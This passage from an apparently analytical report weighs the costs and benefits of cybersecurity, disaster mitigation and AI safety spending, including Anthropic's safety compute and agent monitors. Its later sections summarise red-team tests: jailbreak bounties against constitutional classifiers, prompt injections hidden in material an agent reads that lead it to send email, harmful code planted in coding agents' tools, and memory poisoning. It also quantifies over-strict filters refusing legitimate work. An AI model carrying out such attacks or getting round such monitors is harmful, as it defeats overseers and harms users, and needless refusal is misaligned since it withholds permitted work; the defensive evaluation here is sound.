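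IBM's average of $4.99m is higher than these figures because IBM studies only data breaches, which are more serious than most incidents, and counts lost business as well as recovery. Its average may still understate the risk of a catastrophe. The largest breach in the study exposed about 115,000 records, whereas the breach at Equifax, an American credit-rating company, exposed the records of more than 140 million people. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts Equifax's costs at $221.5m in the short term, at least $575m in legal settlements and at least $1bn in court-ordered security improvements. These total about $1.8bn. Adding that one breach to IBM's 602 would raise the average from $4.99m to almost $8m.

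An average from a few hundred breaches therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes a disaster. This matters more for damage limitation than for prevention. A company can use its own records to estimate how often it suffers small breaches, but the main benefit of containment may come from a breach larger than any it or its competitors have suffered. For this reason, Carfora and Orlando (2024) argue in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* that companies should look at worst cases as well as the expected net benefit of their spending.

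Old losses may also be a poor guide to future ones. Surnow reports that the time between the public disclosure of a software weakness and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A company that could once wait for monthly repairs may now need to pay for much faster ones, even if its own loss record has not changed.

### The company's interest and society's

The evidence that companies spend too little by their own standards is weak. In the CIRA survey, 67% of respondents thought their cybersecurity budget was large enough, down from 74% a year earlier, and 17% thought it was too small. Most were satisfied even though security managers have some reason to ask for more money whether or not it would pay for itself. But these are opinions, and few companies could calculate what the last dollar of their budget saved.

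Statistics Canada's totals show that Canadian businesses spent about nine times as much on prevention and detection as on recovery. In the earlier example with prevention alone, the company spent $2.16m and still had $3.16m of expected harm, a much lower ratio. But recovery spending leaves out lost sales and customers, so the higher Canadian ratio doesn't by itself show that businesses spend too much. In IBM's study, lost business and the cost of detecting and escalating a breach together made up 63% of the total.

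A company's losses from a breach can be larger or smaller than society's. When a customer leaves for a competitor, the company loses a sale, but society may lose very little. But customers also bear some of the harm, and IBM's security head in Canada told CityNews that some companies pass their recovery costs on to clients.

Legal liability can make a company pay for more of the harm to others, as the Equifax settlements did, but it applies unevenly. Surnow notes that the software company SolarWinds was not held liable for a 2020 attack that reached customers through its product.

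The harm to others is also harder to measure. Head Topics' *Cybercrime shifts to con jobs as small businesses lose millions* cites the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, which recorded C$57.7m in losses from targeted email scams in the first half of 2026. The centre guesses that victims report only 5% to 10% of fraud. If the same range applied to these losses, the actual total would be about C$580m to C$1.15bn. Anyone who used the recorded figure to decide how much society should spend on prevention would miss most of the harm.

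### Benefits of preparing for natural disasters

Researchers on natural hazards have tried to measure how protection benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it. The best-known estimates are in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), published by the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that the US Congress established. "Mitigation" here means work done before a disaster, such as raising houses above flood level or strengthening them against earthquakes. The study covered 23 years of federal grants and modelled changes to building design.

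| Measure | Estimated benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Adopting modern building codes instead of those of about 1990 | $11 |
| Federal mitigation grants | $6 |
| Building to a higher standard than the code requires | $4 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $4 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport | $4 |

Because prevented losses cannot be observed, the institute used engineering models to estimate losses with and without each measure. It counted deaths, injuries, business interruptions and property damage. The results depend on the assumed frequency of disasters and the weight given to benefits decades away. The grants were also not a random selection of possible projects, because federal agencies generally required applicants to show that the benefits would exceed the costs.

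A ratio of 6 to 1 is an average, so it does not mean that another dollar would save six. In the running example, the best plan spends $2.31m and reduces expected harm by $7.85m, a ratio of 3.4 to 1, although the last dollar spent on each side saves only one dollar. When the institute studied building above code, it added strength until a further improvement would have cost more than it saved, and the average benefit was still $4 per dollar. High ratios show that the spending was worthwhile, but showing that it was too low requires finding worthwhile projects that nobody has funded.

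The ratios also can't show how to divide a budget between prevention and damage limitation, because mitigation includes both. The institute compared mitigation with doing nothing, not with better rescue services or faster repairs.

Even when mitigation is worthwhile for society, the people who would pay for it may have little reason to do so. A developer who strengthens a block of flats bears the cost, while later owners, tenants and insurers get most of the benefit. Politicians face a similar problem. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US counties' votes in presidential elections with disaster damage and federal spending between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Some relief spending only compensates people for their losses and does not limit the damage.

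Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced later damage by about $15. They used actual damage instead of engineering models, but a few extreme disasters can strongly affect the estimate, and counties that received preparedness money may have differed in other ways from those that did not. The result about voters has a similar weakness, since presidents may send more relief to places where they expect it to win votes.

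Federal funding for mitigation in the United States has become less certain since these studies. In April 2025, the Federal Emergency Management Agency announced that it was ending Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, one of its main grant programmes for mitigation. Twenty states sued, and a federal court ruled in December that ending the programme was unlawful. If Healy and Malhotra are right about voters, a government loses little support by cutting such a programme, even when the projects it funds would save the country several times their cost.

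## What AI companies report spending on safety

AI developers disclose much less about their safety spending than Canadian businesses report to Statistics Canada about cybersecurity. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They cover the computing power it gives to safety research, which is only part of its safety spending. The other evidence is pledges, surveys of companies that use AI, and economists' estimates of how much society should spend.

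### Computing power for safety research

Developers divide their computing power, or "compute", mainly between research and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company divides its research compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of it went to safety work in a sample week in July. Safety work took 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out, so its share of the rest must have been below 6%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations among the work that Anthropic counts as safety.

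Anthropic calls these shares conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose 6% of a company's research compute goes purely to safety and another 10% serves both purposes equally. Its safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if it splits the shared work evenly, and 16% if it counts all of it as safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also warns that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

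No definition will remove this ambiguity. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider how a law or agreement limiting capability research could define that research. They think the boundary is too blurred for an exact definition, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies avoid the limit by relabelling their projects. That is sensible for a limit, but using the same rule to measure safety spending would understate it.

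The draft prospectus Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public devoted about 80 pages to risks but did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

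The public version of the prospectus, from October 2026, allows a rough estimate. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in that period did not serve paying customers. If all of that went to research, research compute cost about $6.5bn, and 6% of it is about $390m, or 2.4% of the company's revenue. This estimate could be well off because it applies one week's share to six months of spending, leaves out salaries, and counts compute for free users and internal use as research.

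OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in 2023. According to Gan, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. The pledge didn't cover compute acquired later, so if the company's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI later broke up its team for this work, which casts doubt on the pledge but doesn't show how much compute the work received. Outside researchers have asked for more. In 2024, Gan reports, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

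| Figure | What it counts as safety | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of the compute secured by 2023 | Alignment of superintelligent systems | Pledge |
| Anthropic: 6% of research compute in one week | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work | Self-reported |
| Anthropic: 12% of compute for research by AI in the same week | The same | Self-reported |
| Anthropic: about $390m of compute in six months | The same | Estimated from the company's accounts and the 6% share |

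None of these safety figures is audited. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but those accounts don't list safety as a separate cost.

### What the research figures leave out

Most of the research that Anthropic counts aims at prevention. Alignment makes a model less likely to do harm, and an evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before release. But a share of research compute leaves out the safeguards that the company runs every day, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic neglects damage limitation.

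Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One monitor checked each action before the agent took it, and a second reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Business Today reports that the second monitor sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. The first monitor mainly prevents harm, while the second can usually only limit it, so someone who knew the cost of each could divide this part of the budget fairly well between the two purposes. But Infobae lists the main measures of oversight as coverage, delay and the rate at which monitors escalate cases, not cost.

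*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. In its invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for other research, such as safety, and 4% for classifiers, which filter out misuse. Counting the classifiers raises the safety share from 4% to 8%. This disclosure would not separate prevention from damage limitation, because the research could serve either purpose. Companies would need to add a category for containment, incident response and recovery.

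Some safety costs don't appear as spending. Anthropic disclosed in its public filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. If a delay like this reduced revenue by 10% for four weeks, it would cost about $250m at the revenue rate of the first half of 2026, well over half of the estimated six-month cost of compute for safety research.

A prospectus may also understate what a company would give up for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices because it wanted to look like a normal company to investors.

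### Surveys of companies that use AI

Companies that use AI agents can reduce risk by restricting what the agents can access, but surveys suggest that many do this badly. Choi cites a 2025 IBM report in which 97% of organisations that had suffered AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 survey, 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed, 79% said that agents created access routes that were hard to monitor, and only 22% applied access rules consistently.

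The 97% figure covers only organisations that had an incident. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies had an incident and 97 of those lacked access controls. We would need to know how many of the other 900 also lacked them to tell whether a lack of access controls is linked to incidents.

| Share of the other 900 companies without controls | Incident rate without controls | Incident rate with controls |
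|---|---|---|
| 97% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 17.7% | 0.7% |

In the first case, companies with controls have incidents as often as companies without them. In the second, they have far fewer, though perhaps partly because careful companies also take other precautions. Even if the controls caused the whole difference of 17 percentage points, they would be worth buying only if they cost less than the harm they avoided. If an incident cost $100,000, the harm avoided would average $17,000 a year per company.

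The Cloud Security Alliance's figures include organisations that had no incidents, but they don't show how much harm excess privileges cause. An agent has more access than it needs whether it can read an unused folder of old menus or every customer's bank details. Restricting access also takes engineers' time and can stop an agent from finishing useful work. In Choi's model, sensible companies leave some of these weaknesses in place, so their existence isn't enough to show underspending.

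The surveys suggest that limiting agents' access may be a neglected way to reduce damage, since an attacker can do less with a hijacked agent that has narrower access. But IBM, a vendor, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, may both have an interest in making the problem look serious.

### Jones's estimate for existential risk

Some economists have tried to work out how much society should spend on AI safety without knowing what companies spend now. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers the risk that AI kills everyone. A typical person divides their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of several years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise:

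u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. Spending reduces the risk as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the share of it that money can eliminate is φ, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and money can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Each life is worth $10m, a standard figure in US government policy, and future generations aren't counted.

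With these inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes considerably with the inputs.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (share of GDP per year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can eliminate only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
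| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the avoidable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

As in Gordon and Loeb's model, the best amount falls whether spending becomes less effective or more effective.

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The runs with zero spending were mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

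These results are hard to reconcile with the inputs. Spending a whole year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10m per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of what it costs. Even the first dollar, which is the most effective, would buy a reduction worth only about 41 cents, so a society with these inputs should spend nothing.

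The formula gives 15.8% because it counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the value of a life by ten. Spending is then worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%.

The case for very large spending therefore depends on a much higher risk than Jones's baseline. A risk that high is plausible, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But those estimates were not specifically for the next ten years. Jones still concludes, in the summary of the published version, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

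One percent of US GDP is roughly $300bn a year. If that were the right amount, AI companies would be spending far too little under any definition of safety. But the paper assumes how effective the spending would be, and it includes no estimate of what society spends now. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones does not claim to know the exact right amount.

The model also leaves out damage limitation. In the model, either everyone dies or nobody does, and money can change only the probability. It can't represent a measure that would let half the population survive, though this would save as many lives on average as halving the probability. Yet the paper's main comparison is with damage limitation during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP to reduce deaths from a disease that was already spreading.

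Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how much a society would pay to make advanced AI certain to be safe. Even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of the risk, they find that it would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, the 10% is the price of removing the risk completely. If the available research could remove only a tenth of the risk, society should pay much less for it, and nothing if it didn't work.

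### What more safety research would cost customers

How much a company gives up by doing extra safety research depends partly on where it gets the resources. Gan models a developer that can take compute for safety either from its customers or from its capability research. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. In the model, safety research makes a permanent loss of human control less likely but not less severe, so all the safety spending is prevention.

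The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety. Safety gets about 9% of research compute, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported. The table shows what happens if all the additional compute for safety comes from serving customers.

| Customer services given up | Probability of catastrophe with a constant safety share | Probability with more safety work early on |
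|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 31% | 30% |

With a constant safety share, each percentage point of services given up reduces the probability by about 1.5 points at first, but by only about 0.3 points between the last two rows. Early safety work does more because it protects people for the rest of the period, and customers give up less for it because the developer has weaker models and less compute to sell.

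Gan asks how to reduce risk most for a given loss of services, not how much customers should give up, so the model can't show whether 5% is too little. The initial 75% probability is a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With an initial probability of 25%, the best plan that reduces customers' services by 11.5% lowers the probability to 14%.

Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research ends. If the developer can use that compute to serve customers immediately, the delay is a large loss, so the compute for extra safety work should usually come from what customers now use. If it can't, taking compute from capability research is usually the smaller loss.

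The answer also depends on capability research's current share of compute. When that share is large, taking away one percentage point causes less delay. Gan finds that, under the 11.5% limit, capability research should give up some of its compute once its share exceeds 64%, even if customers could use all the compute it later releases. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% is higher, but it includes free users and internal use, so its true research share could be lower.

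### When a safeguard costs too much

A company can also overspend on a safeguard, and the cost may fall on customers instead of appearing in its accounts. Suppose a filter screens a million requests a month, 100 of which would lead to harm. It blocks 90 of those but also refuses 1% of the legitimate requests, or about 10,000. If each needless refusal costs a user $5 in lost time, the refusals cost about $50,000 a month. If each harmful answer would do $1,000 of damage, the filter prevents $90,000 of damage and is worth having. At $500 each, it prevents only $45,000, and users would be better off with a less strict filter or none.

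Companies could make this mistake in either direction. One harmful answer may make the news while thousands of needless refusals go unreported, which encourages a company to make its filter too strict. But refusals also drive customers to competitors, while the harm from a bad answer may fall on people who have never used the product. A company that worries mainly about losing customers would make the filter too weak. In Tsoy's model, competition between firms selling very similar products can lead them to aim for slightly too much safety, at least if one leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

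A block rate alone doesn't show whether a safeguard is too strict. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August 2026, according to Soni. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 21,000. It may have been well worth its cost if most of those blocks stopped an agent from leaking data or damaging a system. But if most interrupted harmless work, Anthropic paid for the monitor and also lost some of its agents' work.

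## Tests of filtering, monitoring and sandboxing

In everyday use, a company often can't tell which of the actions its monitor blocked would have done harm. Researchers who test a safeguard launch the attacks themselves, so they can count both the attacks it stops and the legitimate work it disrupts. Most tests measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Many also measure benign task completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still finishes with the safeguard on. To decide whether to buy the safeguard, a company also needs to know its running cost, the delay it causes and the damage a successful attack would do, but tests rarely measure that damage.

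### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can start filtering before training. Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents, and a model that never reads about a dangerous topic should know little about it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for material related to biological threats. Simple rules pick out documents that might be relevant, a machine-learning classifier checks them, and the developer trains the model on what remains. The filter is meant to keep this knowledge out of the model without reducing what it learns about everything else.

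*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modelling those proteins but not others, and the effect was greater in larger models. The loss also affects people who study viruses for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers.

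Training-data filters matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer, so the safeguard has to be in the model itself. According to the protein study, strict filtering is the most durable safeguard of this kind so far, and undoing it takes far more computing power than undoing changes made after training. But the study's estimated cost of reversing it in a language model is still under $100, which might deter casual misusers but hardly determined ones.

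### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer that runs its own model can screen every conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Anthropic built to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons.

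The developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the developer uses them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer after each token (a word or part of a word), so the user can read the answer as it appears. At each check, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the risk is too high.

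Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which they tested automatically. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. The low refusal rate therefore comes from a different version than the one the human attackers tested.

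Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes. A single classifier now reads the request and answer together, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate one. They also added "probes", which need almost no extra computation because they are small calculations on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The table counts a weakness as serious if exploiting it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

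| System | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million queries | Running cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Two stages with probes | Lowest rate of the four | Lowest | 4 |

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in security. Even if the first two systems were equally strong, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses in the second about a quarter of the time. Everyone on the team also worked at Anthropic. But more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add about 1%.

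The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. For a service with a million requests a month, that is 500 requests instead of 3,800. If each needless refusal costs a user $5, as in the earlier example, refusals cost users at most $2,500 a month instead of $19,000. The filter can therefore be worth having even if it prevents much less harm.

### Tool permissions on the AgentDojo test

Agents need protection from prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. The AgentDojo test gives an agent everyday tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in one version of the test, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's task. An agent can complete both tasks in a pair, so a successful attack doesn't always disrupt the user's work.

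*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compares four defences on the same 76 tasks, using AgentDojo's published logs. The first marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The second repeats the user's request while the agent works. The third is a classifier that looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. The fourth is a tool filter, in which a language model reads the task before the agent starts and chooses the tools the agent may use.

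| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Marking outside text | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier and the tool filter stop about the same number of attacks, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But the classifier prevents the agent from finishing more than a third of the tasks it would otherwise complete, while the tool filter doesn't reduce the number it completes. An agent that only has to summarise a meeting doesn't need to send email, so removing that tool gives an attacker fewer ways to misuse the agent and doesn't affect the user.

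Shavit also tested a stricter kind of permission. A language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools needed, the order of the steps, and any details the request specifies, such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the plan. In one test, a user asked who was invited to an event, and the plan allowed only calendar and contact lookups. When a hidden instruction led the agent to try to send an email, the check blocked the email. Writing the plan takes about 3.6 seconds per task, and each check takes a few millionths of a second.

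| Version | Attack success rate | Estimated benign task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Checks tools only | 9.6% | 60.1% |
| Also checks details, but lets the agent read the user's own data freely | 4.3% | 61.4% |
| Checks tools, details and order for every action | 2.0% | 49.1% |

Letting the agent read the user's own data freely didn't let more attacks cause harm, because nearly all of them had to send or change something to cause it. Shavit then had a second model review the actions that the middle version flagged. The second model released seven of the 28 legitimate actions and none of the 226 harmful ones, and took about 3.6 seconds per action.

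These results come from replaying logs rather than running an agent with the checks switched on. An agent might find a way around a blocked action, which would make the checks less effective than they look. It might also find another way to finish the user's task, in which case the checks would disrupt users' work less than they appear to.

### When the classifier pays for itself

Whether a company should buy the AgentDojo classifier depends on how often attackers strike and how much damage they do. Suppose attackers target one task in every 1,000. The classifier lowers benign task completion by 25 percentage points, so the company loses about 250 completed tasks out of the other 999. In return, the chance that the one attack succeeds falls by 37.8 points. If a completed task is worth V and a successful attack does damage D, the classifier is worth having when:

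0.378D > 0.25 × 999V

So D must be more than about 660 times V. If a completed task is worth $10, a successful attack must cost more than about $6,600. The threshold is about 65 times V if attackers target one task in 100, and about 6,600 times V if they target one in 10,000. Few companies know how often attackers target their tasks, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the classifier.

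The threshold is also uncertain because the test had only 76 tasks. The 95% interval for benign task completion with the classifier runs from 31.6% to 52.6%. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would be about 940 at the lower end and 380 at the upper end.

A sandbox could achieve a similar benefit by making successful attacks less damaging. Suppose it stops no attacks and spoils no legitimate work. The classifier cuts the expected damage from an attack by 83%, from 45.7% of D to 7.9%, so the sandbox would have to remove 83% of the damage to prevent as much harm. But the company loses 250 completed tasks by using the classifier and none by using the sandbox, so the sandbox can match the classifier's overall benefit while removing less of the damage.

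| Damage from a successful attack, in completed tasks | Share of damage the sandbox must remove |
|---|---|
| 660 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 77% |

If the harm from a successful attack cancels out the value of 1,000 completed tasks, a sandbox that removes only 28% of the damage is as good as a classifier that stops five out of six successful attacks. A real sandbox would also prevent some legitimate work, so it would have to remove more than 28% of the damage to match the classifier.

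The tool filter stopped slightly more attacks than the classifier without reducing the number of tasks completed, so a company that can use it has no reason to buy the classifier instead. It also makes a sandbox less valuable. A sandbox that removes 80% of the damage saves 36.6% of D per attack if there is no other defence, but only 5.2% if the tool filter is already in place.

The same method can show when a check has become too strict. Moving from the middle version of Shavit's check to the strictest one lowers the attack success rate by 2.3 points and benign task completion by 12.3 points. If attackers target one task in 1,000, the extra strictness is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than the loss of about 5,300 completed tasks. A company could therefore be right to adopt the middle version but not the strictest, even though both stop most attacks.

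### Results with newer models

The AgentDojo comparison used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models resist these attacks much better. In a small trial Shavit ran with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded, even without a defence. A classifier would have had nothing to prevent in that trial but could still have blocked legitimate work.

*AutoDojo* (2026) found something similar with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without a defence, the standard attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. A classifier called PIGuard reduced this to zero but lowered benign task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. If attackers target one task in 1,000, PIGuard is worth using against the standard attacks only if a successful attack does more harm than losing 3,500 completed tasks. But attacks that AutoDojo generated succeeded 8.2% of the time even with PIGuard.

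The risk also depends on how many decisions users leave to the agent. In AutoDojo's banking tests on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the most decisions to the agent, but 13.9% when they specified the task fully. Asking staff to write precise instructions could be a cheap form of prevention, though it takes their time and makes the agent less convenient.

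Results also depend on how researchers score a test. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judge counted 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents as successful, while automatic checks counted 15.4%. The gap was much wider for ordinary work, where GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks according to the judge but only 37.5% according to the checks. A company that estimated the benefit from one test and the lost work from another could get the threshold badly wrong.

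### Monitors and sandboxes for coding agents

Newer models remain vulnerable to some kinds of attack. For example, a model that ignores suspicious instructions in an email can still run a harmful program that looks useful. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, gave a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna real software bugs to fix while attackers tried to damage its computer or steal data. They combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing an attack, and 99.4% of the resulting 340 attacks succeeded when the agent had no defence. Unlike AgentDojo's attacks, these placed instructions in the task itself or hid harmful code in tools and files.

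AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, which are the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, contact another computer or start another program. It checks each call before the operating system carries it out. Fixed rules settle about 97% of calls, and stored decisions settle most of the rest. On average, about eight of the 28,000 calls in a task go to a language model, which judges whether each call is safe and whether the task needs it. The model applies a stricter safety standard to calls that seem less necessary. If it rejects a call, the agent gets an error message and can continue with the rest of its work.

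Joos and Pradel compared this with defences that intervene at other points:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Classifier on the initial request | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Comparison of each action with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| Monitor that reacts after an event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| Fixed rules for commands | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Classifier on each action | 11.5% | 1.2% |
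| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed rules alone | 0% | 8.2% |

The setup in the last row is close to a very strict sandbox. With no model to judge unusual requests, AgentBouncer denies everything that its rules don't explicitly allow. This stops every attack but prevents the agent from saving changes to its files. The rules were general. A company whose agent always does the same job could write strict rules that still let it work.

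The monitor that reacts after an event can stop a program that it classifies as harmful, but by then 24 attacks had taken full effect and another 37 had done part of their damage. It also added about 210 seconds and 3.5 cents to each task, compared with 47 seconds and 0.36 cents for AgentBouncer.

A company that runs 1,000 tasks would pay $3.60 for AgentBouncer and wait an extra 13 hours in total. If attackers target one of those tasks, AgentBouncer lowers their chance of success by about 89 percentage points. For a company that runs its agents overnight and doesn't mind the delay, AgentBouncer is worth using if a successful attack would cost more than about $4. If each hour of delay costs $50, the attack would have to cost more than about $740. The delay is then the main cost, and it wouldn't appear in a safety budget.

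These figures ignore small changes in completed work, which the test could not measure well because it had only 85 tasks without attacks, so each task counts for more than a percentage point. Joos and Pradel designed AgentBouncer themselves and had to adapt some of the competing defences to their coding agent, which may have put those defences at a disadvantage. When they used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for both the agent and the judge, attacks succeeded 7.65% of the time, so the result does not depend on a single model.

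### The cost of defences when nobody attacks

Many agents save notes from one conversation for use in later ones, so an attacker who plants a false note could mislead the agent long afterwards. But most of an agent's work involves no attack, so even a small downside per task can outweigh a defence's benefit. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured this downside for four defences of an agent's memory.

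The first defence searches each message for suspicious phrases, and the second checks where the message came from. The third uses a language model to judge whether the message looks suspicious. The fourth uses a language model to decide whether to trust each saved note when the agent retrieves it. Bhowmik tested the defences on 255 questions about five long conversations that contained no attacks, and repeated each test three times.

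| Defence | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases | 0% | None | +0.7 |
| Check of origin | 0% | None | +0.8 |
| Model checks each message | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages | +4.7 |
| Model checks each retrieved note | 3.0% | 2.2% of notes | +0.6 |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of notes | +4.7 |

None of the defences noticeably reduced accuracy. Bhowmik does not treat the 4.7-point gains as real benefits, because blocking one message changes what the agent later remembers. Even the origin check, which never blocked anything, coincided with a 9-point change in one conversation.

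Accuracy also doesn't reflect all the lost information. The model that checked retrieved notes withheld at least one note in 14.9% of questions. Reviewers examined 50 of the withheld notes and found good reason to distrust only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but the agent went from a right answer to a wrong one in only three of those cases. Missing notes might do more harm in work where every detail matters.

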